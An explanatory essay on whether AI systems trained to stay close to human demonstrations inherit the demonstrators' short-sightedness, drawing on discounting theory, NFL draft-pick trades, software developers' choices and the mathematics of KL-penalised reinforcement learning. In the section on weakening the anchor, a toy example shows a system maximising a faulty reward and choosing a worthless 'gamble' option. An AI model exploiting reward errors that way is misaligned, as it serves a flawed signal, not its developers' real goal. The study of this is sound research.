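# How Anchoring to Human Demonstrations Inherits Demonstrator Myopia

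## Short time horizons, demonstrations and anchoring

Developers train many AI systems on records of what people did. A robot arm can learn table tennis from a human player's strokes, a game program can learn from experts' moves, and a language model can learn from text that people wrote. The people whose actions or text are recorded are called demonstrators, and anchoring is any training rule that keeps what the system learns close to what they did. Anchoring is appealing because demonstrators mostly know how to do the job, and a system that acts much as they do is easier to predict than one that searches freely for whatever scores well.

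Human demonstrations contain habits that a developer would rather not copy. One is myopia, which means giving later outcomes less weight than the task's true objective does, whatever the cause. For example, a driver might brake late, or a programmer might choose a quick fix. Demonstrations include these choices alongside skilled ones, with no labels to distinguish them. When does a system that stays close to human behaviour copy people's time horizon as well as their skill?

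### Policies, rewards and discounting

The question needs some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by pursuing a numerical reward. A policy, π, is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. A reward, R, is a number for how good the result of one step is. To compare whole courses of events, Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the standard sum

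G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. At γ = 1 delay costs nothing. Near 0, only the immediate reward counts. Economists often work with a discount rate ρ instead, as in the discounted-utility model that Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) review in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. The two are linked by γ = 1/(1+ρ), so a γ of 0.95 means a discount rate of about 5% a step.

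Exponential discounting weights a reward at delay t by γᵗ, so the weight falls by the same fraction at every step. Hyperbolic discounting uses the weight 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, a reward loses half its weight in the first step, but only a twelfth of its remaining weight from t = 10 to t = 11. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, describe a simpler relative, present bias, which gives immediate rewards full weight and multiplies the weight of all later rewards by one extra factor below 1, on top of exponential discounting.

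The shape of the discount curve matters as well as its steepness. Only exponential discounting guarantees that a person who prefers one stream of rewards to another will still prefer it as both draw nearer, a result that Skalse and Abate take from earlier work. A hyperbolic discounter can make a plan and then drop it when the time comes to act, even without learning anything new.

### A choice between "now" and "wait"

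A small invented example shows what is at stake. An agent has two options. "Now" pays 1 at once. "Wait" pays nothing until five steps have passed, and then pays 3. The task's true discount factor is γ = 0.95, while the demonstrator discounts at γ_d = 0.7. Waiting is then worth

- 3 × 0.95⁵ = 2.32 by the task's standard
- 3 × 0.7⁵ = 0.50 by the demonstrator's

"Now" is worth 1 to both. The demonstrator takes the 1, and loses more than half of what the task had to offer.

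The two options are equal at a discount factor of about 0.80. A demonstrator at 0.85 is also more impatient than the task requires, but still waits, because 3 × 0.85⁵ is 1.33. This choice therefore shows only whether a demonstrator's discount factor is above or below 0.80. Other choices have different thresholds, so the same person can look patient in one part of a record and hasty in another.

### Four causes that look alike

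An observer who sees the demonstrator take 1 every time cannot tell why, because a discount factor of 0.7 is only one of several possible explanations. The numbers in the table below are illustrative, and everyone except the person in the top row weighs later rewards as the task does.

| Cause | How it leads to "now" | A change after which the same person waits |
|---|---|---|
| Time preference | The demonstrator discounts at 0.7 a step, so waiting is worth 0.50 | Raise the later reward from 3 to 6 |
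| Limited planning depth | The demonstrator works out consequences four steps ahead, so the 3 never enters the sum | Point out what happens at step five |
| Short evaluation window | A supervisor scores results for four steps, so waiting scores 0 | Go on scoring until step five |
| Incentive for early results | A bonus of 1.5 for finishing at once lifts "now" to 2.5 | Drop the bonus |

Frederick and colleagues use "time preference" only for a preference for immediate over delayed utility, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty. The distinction matters for myopia too. Suppose the demonstrator thinks there is a one-in-five chance at every step that the promised 3 will vanish. Its expected value is then 3 × 0.8⁵, or 0.98, so even a perfectly patient person with that belief takes the 1. If the belief is correct, this is good judgement,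 and whoever valued waiting at 2.32 is mistaken. If it is wrong, the choice comes from a false belief, but in the record it looks exactly like impatience.

Planning depth is how many steps ahead a person works out consequences, regardless of how much weight they give them. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* measures it with a puzzle in which people collect gems along a network of paths, comparing their routes with those of simulated planners that look from one to eight gems ahead. Each planner lists every path that reaches its number of gems without crossing the same point twice, takes the shortest, and repeats. The one-gem planner heads for the nearest gem and may run into a dead end because it doesn't consider later gems, not because it prefers early ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, also separate planning depth from discounting when they simulate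 short-sighted people. One version lowers the discount factor, another discounts hyperbolically, and a third counts rewards fully for a fixed number of steps and ignores the rest. Studies of real people can separate them too, and *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* treats planning and choice over time as separate measures.

Poor foresight need not end in a sharp cut-off, and when it fades gradually it becomes very hard to tell from time preference. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, work through the case of perfectly patient people who can only guess at later rewards. Each person imagines the reward and arrives at an estimate that is right on average but noisy, and noisier the further off the reward lies. Someone who knows this will sensibly pull the estimate back toward the average for rewards of that kind. If that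 average is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, a reward u at delay t gets an average estimate of

u / (1 + αt)

where α is the noise variance added per step, divided by the variance of rewards of that kind. This is the hyperbolic formula with α in place of k, and no impatience went into deriving it. In the example, any α above 0.4 brings the average estimate of the 3 below 1.

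Gabaix and Laibson also support this point with an experiment on monkeys by Blanchard and Hayden. The monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10% a second when they made an abstract choice on a computer screen, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. If researchers had inferred the monkeys' discount factor from either task alone, their predictions for the other would have been badly wrong.

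An evaluation window is the period after an action within which someone observes and scores its results. A short time horizon in demonstrations may come from this window rather than from the demonstrator. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) distinguish how much an agent values outcomes at different times from when someone assesses those outcomes. One of their test questions offers $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. If only results within the next few years count, the smaller sum is the only coherent choice, even for a patient chooser.

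Incentives for early results can affect behavior even when the window is long. A builder whose client pays extra for finishing this month may foresee next year's repairs and know that the client will see them too, but the bonus can still outweigh them.

Some experiments could distinguish these causes. A large enough increase in the later reward will sway a person with a strong time preference, and it can also outweigh a bonus, but no increase will sway someone who never looks as far as step five or whose supervisor stops scoring at step four. On Gabaix and Laibson's account, a noisy forecaster should look more patient with experience and time to think, and has no wish to restrict future choices. A present-biased person who is aware of the problem may want to restrict them, like the smoker in Ericson and Laibson's example who flushes the cigarettes away. Ericson and Laibson add that even such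 people may avoid binding themselves when the future is uncertain, so not wanting commitment is weak evidence against present bias. Training data rarely include these variations. For example, a driving log records one set of delays and payoffs under one employer's rules.

The cause still matters when deciding what to do about a copied short horizon. A demonstrator who failed to see the 3 would probably agree, once shown it, that waiting was better, so a system that copies "now" from that person copies a mistake. If the demonstrator has a settled time preference, the choice isn't a mistake of this kind. The demonstrator's value for the later reward differs from the value assigned in the task, and somebody has to decide which one the system should use.

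### Task length is a different quantity

In current writing about AI, "time horizon" can also mean the length of task that a model can complete, which is unrelated to how an agent weighs the future. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the phrase this way and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and takes the time they need as the length of each task. It then fits a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

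The result measures difficulty. It does not measure how long a model can work unattended, as one of the method's main authors points out in a note published by METR (2026), because models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

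The METR note from January 2026 reported that task length had grown about sixfold in nine months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented newer evidence on public models' abilities in AI research. Completing longer tasks is not evidence of patience. A model might finish a job that takes an expert two days and still always choose the repair that passes today's tests and causes trouble next month. Conversely, a one-line program that always picks "wait" collects the 3 every time, though it can do nothing else.

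### Forms of anchoring

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of anchoring. It trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's next action. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes the imitator as learning to match the demonstrator's distribution over actions in the situations the demonstrator met. If demonstrators choose "now" nine times in ten, a successful clone does too. The calculation doesn't use rewards or discount factors. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) contrasts this with methods that infer the demonstrator's hidden objective and then pursue it. In those methods, a demonstrator's short horizon can do damage by distorting the inference.

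Other methods do pursue a reward, but charge the system for straying. They start from a reference policy, μ, which is a model of the demonstrated behaviour, and look for the policy that maximises

expected return − β × (distance of π from μ)

The anchor strength, β, sets the penalty for departing from μ, so a larger β means closer imitation. The return can use the correct γ of 0.95 while μ still reflects the habits of people who discount at 0.7.

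Restricting a system to recorded actions rules out departures from the demonstrations instead of penalizing them. This restriction is common in offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new trials, to learn a policy for obtaining high reward. Because the system cannot test unfamiliar actions, some methods let it choose only among actions that the record contains for similar situations. If no demonstrator ever waited, the reward of 3 for waiting appears nowhere in the data.

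Language models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on example answers that people wrote or selected, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains the model to produce outputs that a second model predicts raters will prefer, usually with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned version. Raters score or compare outputs rather than demonstrate what to do. Demonstrators can therefore pass on a short time horizon through the answers they write, and raters can do so through the outputs they approve.

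### What would count as inheritance

In the example, a trained system has inherited the demonstrator's myopia if it keeps choosing "now" even though its stated objective, with γ = 0.95, favours waiting. For a system that uses a reward, the stated objective is the return it is supposed to maximise. Pure behaviour cloning has no such return, so the standard has to be the purpose the developers built the system for.

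A system that chooses "now" has not necessarily inherited its demonstrators' myopia. A developer may have set γ to 0.7 on purpose, in which case the system is doing as instructed. The system may also lack the skill to get through the five steps, or have good grounds to doubt that the 3 will arrive. Because inheritance is a causal claim, testing it requires training a second system with the same rewards and task discount factor, but on demonstrations from equally skilled people who wait. If the second system waits, the first one learned to choose "now" from its demonstrators. Weakening the anchor is an easier test but a less conclusive one, because it also changes how much skill the system keeps and how far it strays into situations that the demonstrations do not cover.

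## How short-sighted expert demonstrators are

A system can inherit a short horizon only from demonstrators who have one. Developers pick demonstrators for their skill, so if the people who know a job best also give its later results proper weight, anchoring a system to them carries little risk of myopia. The evidence on whether they do covers only a few professions, and the best of it comes from professional sport.

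### Football teams that borrow from next year

The National Football League (NFL), the top American football league, holds an annual draft in which teams take turns choosing college players, starting with the team with the worst record. Each turn is a pick, and a full cycle of turns is a round. Teams can trade picks, including picks in later drafts, so a team that wants another player now can give up a better pick next year. General managers and coaches make these trades with a lot of money at stake, and teams have had since 1936 to learn how to draft well.

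Massey and Thaler (2005), in *Overconfidence vs. Market Efficiency in the National Football League*, worked out the exchange rate between years from 276 trades made between 1988 and 2004. Of these, 63 involved picks from more than one draft. They gave the m-th pick in the current draft the value

v(m) = exp(−a(m − 1)ᵇ)

so that the first pick is worth 1, and a and b control how quickly the value falls after that. A pick y years away has the same value divided by (1 + ρ)ʸ, where ρ is the discount rate. They assumed that the two sides of each trade were worth the same, and looked for the a, b and ρ that came closest to balancing all the trades. The best-fitting ρ was 173.8% a year. That is a discount factor of 0.37, so a pick loses nearly two-thirds of its value by being a year away.

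A rule of thumb explains much of this number. Teams expected to gain a round by waiting a year, so a third-round pick now would get a second-round pick in the next draft. Of 26 trades that swapped one current pick for one future pick, 18 followed the rule. On Massey and Thaler's curve, the middle pick of the first round is worth 0.39, the middle pick of the second 0.12, and the middle pick of the third 0.05. The rule therefore implies a discount rate of 225% between the first and second rounds but only 140% between the second and third. A stable time preference would not produce such different rates, which suggests that teams were following a convention. A patient team could have traded a third-round pick for a second-round pick the next year, then traded that for a first-round pick the year after, ending up with a pick worth nearly eight times as much at market values.

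Later estimates are lower but still steep. Massey and Thaler lowered their own estimate to 136%, the figure cited in *Deferring draft picks* (Chandrakumaran, Larkin and colleagues, 2024). At that rate, a pick worth 100 this year is worth about 42 if it is a year away. (That paper's example gives 64, but 100 divided by 2.36 is 42.) *The NFL as "not for long"* (Duquette and Cebula, 2024) uses trades from 2011, when a new labour agreement set a pay scale for drafted players and capped the length of their contracts. Across 61 trades up to 2022, the average rate was more than 100% a year.

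The position of next year's pick is uncertain because it depends on how teams perform in the meantime. Massey and Thaler thought this uncertainty contributed to the high rate but could not explain all of it. Duquette and Cebula recalculated every trade with an adjustment for the uncertainty, and the median rate was still over 100%. Their sample is small, at five or six trades a year, but the result agrees with the earlier work.

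If teams have become more patient with practice, they have done so slowly. In a student paper, *Exploring the Evolution of the NFL Draft Pick Trade Market Over Time*, Nathanson (2023) covers 856 trades over forty years and finds a rate of 179% for 1983–1992, with an uneven decline since then. Massey and Thaler found no such decline between the two halves of their own period. Their estimates were 159% and 173.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

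Individual rates also vary widely around the averages. Taylor, Medcalfe and colleagues (2018) calculated rates from −172.5% to 625.8% for 61 trades made between 2002 and 2016. A rate below −100% would give the future pick a negative value, which makes no sense as a time preference. Some of these deals must have depended on things that the standard price chart for picks leaves out, and the average is a poor guide to any one manager.

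A high discount rate isn't necessarily myopic either, because the task itself may justify it. Chandrakumaran and colleagues tried to estimate a justified rate for the Australian Football League, which has a similar draft. They compared players' contributions in their first season with those over their whole career, and got a discount of 42% to 51% a year, depending on the pick. In actual trades, teams had discounted future picks by up to 120%, and nearly all teams valued current picks more highly. The benchmark depends heavily on using the first season to measure delay, so the exact figure is debatable. Still, it suggests that only part of a triple-digit rate should count as short-sightedness.

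The better-known dispute about the draft is over Massey and Thaler's main claim, that teams overpay for the earliest picks compared with later picks in the same draft. They found that a pick's surplus value, which is the worth of the player's performance minus his pay, rose through the first round while trade prices fell steeply. Brill and Wyner (2024), in *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function*, reply that the prices may be rational if teams care most about finding elite players. Duquette and Cebula, in *The Economics of the NFL Draft*, object to the data that Massey and Thaler used. Brill and Wyner do not discuss the discount rate on future picks, and their argument does not affect the estimate of that rate, which comes from trade prices and needs no measure of how players perform.

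Their argument does affect how much the impatience harms the team. If teams overvalue early picks, next year's first-round pick is worth less to the team than its trade value suggests, and borrowing against it does less harm. If Brill and Wyner are right that elite talent justifies the trade value, the team gives up that full value.

Several writers suggest that managers may trade this way because their jobs are insecure. Nathanson suggests that a general manager who must win at once or be fired will discount more heavily, and Brill and Wyner also name job security as a possible motive. Sports Info Solutions' *Revisiting Our Draft Pick Value Curve* calls heavy discounting "not unreasonable" when almost nobody employed by a team can count on staying for long. In the only direct test, Taylor and colleagues found that the discount rate was higher when the head coach of the team giving up the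 future pick had been there longer. This counts against the explanation if long-serving coaches are more secure than new ones, but not if they are closer to losing their jobs. Massey and Thaler concede that they cannot tell from trades whether the impatience belongs to the owners or to the people they employ.

### Software developers and later savings

Software developers face a more ordinary version of the problem when they choose between adding a feature now and saving work later. In *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019) put this choice to 129 people in six countries, all but 13 of them professionals. Each imagined managing a project with a week to spare. They could spend the week building a feature planned for the next stage, or adding a software library that provided no new features but had a 60% chance of saving some days of work over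 the life of the project. Respondents gave the smallest saving that would make them choose the library, first for a one-year project and then for projects lasting up to ten years.

If people demand a bigger saving when the project is longer, the researchers count that as discounting. The formula is

discount rate = ln(F/P) / t

where P is the saving demanded at the start, F the saving demanded after a further delay, and t that delay in years. Someone who wants twice the saving for one extra year has a rate of ln 2, or 69%.

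The questions came from an earlier study of 33 developers at two large Greek companies. Fagerholm and colleagues report that the median rate in that study was about 70% when the saving moved from one year to two, and about 40% when it moved from four years to five. This formula compounds continuously. With the yearly compounding used for football picks, the 70% becomes about 100%, which is close to the recent football average. The larger study also found a positive median rate that fell as the project got longer, but the savings respondents wanted ranged from one day to 700 days.

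The projects were imaginary, and lengthening a project changes more than the delay. A library is more likely to fall out of use over ten years than over one. Ten days is also a smaller share of a ten-year project, so respondents might ask for a larger saving just to keep it in proportion. The researchers fixed the chance of success at 60% to keep doubts about the library from affecting the answers, but experienced developers may not have believed that number.

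Respondents with broader experience discounted less, but the study found no detectable relation between discounting and years of work, age or training in software engineering. It measured breadth by asking respondents which of seven areas they had been responsible for, such as testing, maintenance or project management. The researchers scored each person by the area under a curve of how much value a saving kept as it moved from one year away to ten. Someone who demands the same saving at every horizon scores 9. The median was 2.46 for people with narrow experience, 4.26 for the middle group and 9 for the broadest, so the typical respondent in the broadest group barely discounted.

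That is a large difference, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Having worked in several roles was the only one of five background factors to show an effect (p = 0.02). If none of the five mattered and the tests were independent, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Fagerholm and colleagues speculate that people who have worked in several roles find it easier to picture distant consequences. Alternatively, patient people may be more likely to end up with varied careers.

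Football executives and software developers are not representative of physicians, chief financial officers or traders, whose decisions take different lengths of time to produce results and who face different incentives.

### Real impatience or a product of measurement

Estimates of discount rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Fagerholm and colleagues note that most published estimates, for people of all kinds, lie between 0% and 500% a year. The 174% estimate for football is well within that range, and some economists think many of the high estimates are wrong.

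Part of the problem is that people value each additional unit of money less than the last. Suppose someone is indifferent between 100 now and 150 in a year. Measured in money, their discount rate is 50%. But if their utility grows with the square root of money, 150 gives them only 1.22 times as much utility as 100, so their discount rate on utility is 22%. To account for this, *Discounting Behavior* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2011) estimated the utility and discount functions together, using several tasks given to a representative sample of 413 Danish adults. The average discount rate was 5.6% a year.

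They also tested for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the present-bias model described earlier, and found no evidence of it. They found modest support for some other forms of declining discount rate, but the declines were too small to matter much in practice. Reviewing earlier experiments, Andersen and colleagues concluded that the one clear pattern was non-constant discounting in some samples of university students. They then tested Danish students, whose rates did decline with delay, but from a much lower starting point than earlier studies had led them to expect.

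Distorted time perception could produce the same appearance. Suppose that a delay of t feels like ln(1 + ct)/c, where a larger c means that long delays shrink more in the mind. Suppose also that the person discounts steadily, at a rate r, over this felt time. The weight on a reward at delay t is then

exp(−r × ln(1 + ct)/c) = (1 + ct)^(−r/c)

When r equals c, this becomes 1/(1 + ct), the hyperbolic formula. The person has a constant discount rate but a poor sense of how long things take. Gabaix and Laibson derive the same formula from noisy forecasts, so we can infer very little about the cause from the shape of the curve alone.

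An experiment with 178 participants measured both parts, using real payments for the money choices and a separate task for how long delays of one day to one year felt. After correcting for felt time, discount rates were roughly constant from one week onwards, but they were still higher when one option was a payment today. The correction therefore removes most of the hyperbolic curve but leaves present bias, which Andersen and colleagues failed to find.

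The disagreement is far from settled. *Discounting health and money* (Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2018) lists earlier comparisons of the competing models. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting fitted best in three studies of money, while constant discounting did at least as well as its rivals in three others. Present bias may be real for some people and some rewards without being general. The expert studies don't help settle the question. NFL teams can trade picks only two years ahead, so the data contain almost no comparisons between two distant dates, which would distinguish present bias from steady impatience. The software developers' falling discount rates are consistent with true hyperbolic discounting, but also with compressed time and noisy forecasts.

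People's discount rates also depend on what they are discounting. Attema and colleagues interviewed 505 residents of the Paris region, aged 30 to 50, using a method that needs no assumption about utility. They asked people whether they would rather have an improvement in the early or the later part of a twenty-year period, and moved the dividing point until the two parts were equally attractive. In the health version, the improvement was relief from mild, constant back pain. In the money version, it was 20% more purchasing power. The median discount rates were 2.2% for health and 6.5% for money. At 6.5%, the first seven years are worth about as much as the remaining thirteen. At 2.2%, the dividing point is close to nine years.

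Constant discounting fitted both sets of answers better than any of the hyperbolic models tested. All the choices were hypothetical, which makes the exact rates less reliable. But the gap between health and money is large enough that a doctor's choices about money may be a poor guide to the horizon in their treatment decisions. The gap also matters for language models, because researchers benchmark them with money questionnaires.

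The table puts the main estimates on a common scale.

| Who chose | What they weighed | Estimated rate per year | What 100 is worth if a year away |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFL teams, 1988–2004 (Massey and Thaler) | Current and future picks | 173.8% | 37 |
| NFL teams, 2011–2022 (Duquette and Cebula) | Current and future picks | Above 100% on average | Below 50 |
| Greek software developers (reported by Fagerholm and colleagues) | A feature now or a later saving of work | About 70% from year one to year two, compounded continuously | About 50 |
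| Danish adults (Andersen and colleagues) | Money | 5.6% | 95 |
| Paris residents (Attema and colleagues) | Purchasing power | 6.5% | 94 |
| Paris residents (Attema and colleagues) | Relief from back pain | 2.2% | 98 |

The large gap between the professionals and the general public doesn't show that experts are more impatient, because no two of these populations faced the same choice. The Danish and Parisian estimates come from methods designed to remove the effect of curved utility, while the football and software figures include it along with everything else that affects a decision at work. A general manager who trades picks at a rate of 150% may well discount personal savings at 6%. Only the software study could have compared trained people with beginners on the same task, but its 13 students were too few to attempt it.

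The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that AI developers who recruit experts as demonstrators cannot assume those experts will be patient. Football executives are impatient about draft picks despite their skill, long practice and the high stakes, and software developers with years of experience are still impatient about maintenance. For anchoring, the discount rate experts apply at work matters more than the one they would report for money in a questionnaire, because the rate at work shapes the recorded actions.

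### What a copy takes from each cause

Job insecurity is the case where a demonstrator's good reason most clearly fails to carry over. Suppose that a club's true discount factor is 0.95 a year. Its manager agrees with that, but gains nothing from results that arrive after a dismissal, and faces a chance q of dismissal every year. The manager's own discount factor is then

γ_d = 0.95 × (1 − q)

A discount rate of 100% (γ_d = 0.5) requires a q of 47%, and Massey and Thaler's 173.8% requires 62%. Even in football, few managers can expect a risk that high every year, so the risk of dismissal probably explains only part of the discounting. A much smaller risk can still change a decision. If q is 25%, γ_d is 0.71. If each step in the earlier choice between 1 now and 3 after five steps is a year, waiting is worth only 0.55 to this manager, so taking the 1 is rational for the manager even though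 waiting is worth 2.32 to the club.

A system that clones the manager also takes the 1, copying a response to a risk it doesn't face. It has no job to lose in year two, and the club would get the 3 in year five whoever was in charge by then. A manager who signs a secure five-year contract can start waiting the next day, but a system trained on the old record will keep choosing "now".

Uncertainty about where a future pick will fall is different, because a system that trades picks faces it too. The system should therefore discount future picks somewhat, and a developer who removed that discount to encourage patience would make the system worse.

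Every trade that follows the convention of gaining a round by waiting a year has an impatient side and a patient side, and both appear in the record. A clone trained on all the teams would learn both to borrow and to lend at the going rate. It would learn the rate correctly but not when to accept it, because nothing in the data would show that lending was the better choice.

A clone never uses an estimate of the demonstrators' discount rate, so errors in measuring that rate do it no harm. They matter when a developer tries to correct for the demonstrators' impatience. In the example with 100 now and 150 later, a developer who corrected for a rate of 50%, when the rate on utility was 22%, would build a system that waited too long. If the demonstrators seem impatient because they misperceive time, their recorded choices may still be mistakes they would want fixed, and showing them the delays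 more concretely might change their choices.

Real records mix these causes together. Nathanson points out that a team with an ageing star quarterback has better reason to trade for immediate help than a team that is rebuilding. A list of trades shows which picks changed hands, but not how old the quarterback was or how long the manager's contract had left. Without that information, a system can only learn an average of everyone's impatience, and it will apply that average both to teams that need to win this year and to teams that can wait.

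## Penalties for departing from the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning has no mechanism for correcting a short-sighted habit. A system that also pursues a reward can break the habit if the penalty for departing from its demonstrators is small enough. For the choice between "now" and "wait", the threshold is easy to calculate.

### The best policy under a penalty

The usual measure of how far a policy π has moved from the reference policy μ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

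KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a)/μ(a)]

For each action a, the KL divergence takes the logarithm of how many times more likely π is than μ to choose a, then averages over the choices π makes. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe it as the average amount of evidence an unsure observer gets that π, not μ, is in control when watching π act.

Divergence from the demonstrator is a lopsided measure. If a demonstrator waits 7.7% of the time, a system that always waits has a divergence of ln(1/0.077), or 2.56, because it keeps doing something the demonstrator rarely does. A system that always takes "now" has a divergence of only 0.08. Both systems drop one of the demonstrator's two behaviours entirely, but the divergence is about thirty times larger for the system that drops the common one.

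With this measure, the anchored system looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − β × Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/μ(a)]

where Q(a) is the value of action a by the task's own standard, and the probabilities π(a) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the solution in a few lines. Add a multiplier λ to enforce the constraint, differentiate with respect to each π(a), and set the result to zero:

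Q(a) − β(ln[π(a)/μ(a)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives ln π(a) = ln μ(a) + Q(a)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials, and writing s for the situation, the best policy is

π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/β)

The system multiplies each of the demonstrator's probabilities by a factor that grows with the action's value. The factor grows steeply when β is small and is nearly flat when β is large. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

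When a task has several steps, Q(s,a) has to be the action's value after subtracting the penalties for later departures. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives this version of the formula. It excludes any action to which μ gives zero probability, whatever the value of β. As β shrinks to zero, the formula turns into ordinary planning over the remaining actions.

### When the system starts to wait

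To use the formula, we need to know how often the demonstrator waits. A common assumption is that people choose noisily, with probabilities proportional to exp(value/τ). When τ is small, they almost always take the option they value more. When it is large, they often take the other one. Putting this into the formula for the anchored policy gives the log-odds of waiting, which is the logarithm of the chance of "wait" divided by the chance of "now":

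log-odds of waiting = (demonstrator's value gap)/τ + (true value gap)/β

Each gap is the value of waiting minus the value of "now". The gap is 0.50 − 1 = −0.50 for the demonstrator, who discounts at 0.7, and 2.32 − 1 = 1.32 by the task's standard. The first term favors "now" and the second favors "wait", and β controls only the second.

| Anchor strength β | Chance of waiting, noisier demonstrator (τ = 0.2) | Chance of waiting, more consistent demonstrator (τ = 0.05) |
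|---|---|---|
| No reward, pure copy | 7.7% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 24% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 96% |

The system usually waits once β falls below τ × 1.32/0.50, or about 2.6τ. This threshold is 0.53 for the noisier demonstrator and 0.13 for the more consistent one. Both demonstrators have the same discount factor and make the same mistake, but β must be much lower for the system to overcome the mistake when it comes from the more consistent one. This is awkward for developers, who usually take consistency as a sign of good data.

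The formula depends on the demonstrators only through μ, so τ need not represent noise in any one person's choices. If 7.7% of demonstrators always wait and the rest never do, the recorded frequencies and the anchored policy are the same as if every demonstrator waited 7.7% of the time.

Inheriting a demonstrator's impatience does harm only where the demonstrator's discounting has reversed the ranking of the options. Someone who discounts at 0.85 still prefers waiting, and waits 84% of the time at τ = 0.2. Both terms in the log-odds are positive in this case, so the anchor helps.

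### Why not weaken the anchor?

Setting β to 0.1 and ignoring the demonstrator is risky despite these numbers, because the reward may be wrong. A system that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

Adding a third option, "gamble", to the example shows the trade-off. "Gamble" is worth nothing, but a fault in the reward signal values it at 4. Demonstrators know it is worthless and choose it one time in a million. With the noisier demonstrator, "wait" overtakes "now" when β drops below 0.53, and "gamble" overtakes "wait" when β drops below about 0.15. Between those two values, the system favors "wait", as the developer wants. At β = 0.1, the system almost always waited before "gamble" was added, but now it almost always gambles.

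With the more consistent demonstrator, no value of β makes "wait" the top choice. As β falls, "gamble" overtakes "now" at about 0.22, before "wait" does, and stays ahead of both at all lower values. The demonstrator avoids waiting almost as reliably as gambling, and the penalty doesn't depend on whether people avoid an action because it is a bad idea or because its payoff comes late. The developer would have to fix the reward or the demonstrations instead.

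*GUI-Libra* (2026), which trained models to operate apps and websites, found a similar trade-off in practice. In a live Android phone environment, a model with supervised training alone succeeded 13% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient of 0.001 raised this to 25%, while a coefficient of 0.05 or no penalty gave about 20%. The experiment did not measure patience, and its coefficients are not comparable with the values of β in the example, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, every threshold would also be ten times larger.

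### Patience that must be repeated

So far, "wait" has been a single decision that binds the system for all five steps. In practice, the choice to wait often has to be made repeatedly. An investor can sell on any day, and a programmer halfway through a careful repair can still switch to the quick fix. Suppose the system can take the 1 at any of the five steps, and the reference policy waits only 7.7% of the time at each. Each step of waiting then adds a penalty of 2.56β, so waiting through all five adds 12.8β, compared with 2.56β for one binding decision.

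The extra reward for waiting is still 1.32. At β = 0.2, the penalty for a single binding decision is 0.51, well below that reward, but the total penalty for five separate decisions is 2.56, nearly twice the reward. With separate decisions, the system completes the wait more than half the time only if β is below about 0.10, compared with 0.53 when it can bind itself. An anchor that does little harm in a single decision can therefore stop a system from carrying out a long plan, even though the task, rewards and discount factor are the same.

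Penalties add up in the same way when a language model writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In RLHF, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the reward usually comes at the end of the answer, while the KL penalty applies to each token. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) applies this to training that rewards a model when its final answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the reasoning throughout incurs a penalty at every changed token, whereas changing only the final answer incurs a penalty at just a few. The penalty therefore favours changes concentrated in one place over changes such as sustained patience, which has to show up repeatedly.

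The 12.8β figure depends on two assumptions. One is that later penalties count in full. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) uses an objective that discounts penalties at the same rate as rewards. With γ = 0.95, this lowers the total only slightly, to 11.6β.

The other assumption, that the temptation is as strong at the last step as at the first, matters much more. A steady discounter finds waiting easier as the 3 gets closer. With three steps to go, a demonstrator who discounts at 0.7 values the 3 at 1.03 and already leans slightly toward waiting. If the reference policy reflects this, most of the penalty comes from the first two steps, the total penalty for waiting is about 4.9β, and the threshold for β rises to 0.27.

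The total penalty is even lower if the 7.7% comes from a minority of patient people, because anyone who waits once is one of them and will wait again. A reference policy that takes earlier steps into account will predict this, so the system incurs a penalty of 2.56β at the first step and none after that. The same first choices in a record are therefore compatible with a total penalty of 12.8β, 4.9β or 2.56β. To tell which applies, a developer would need to see what demonstrators do after they have begun to wait, and a record of impatient people contains few such cases.

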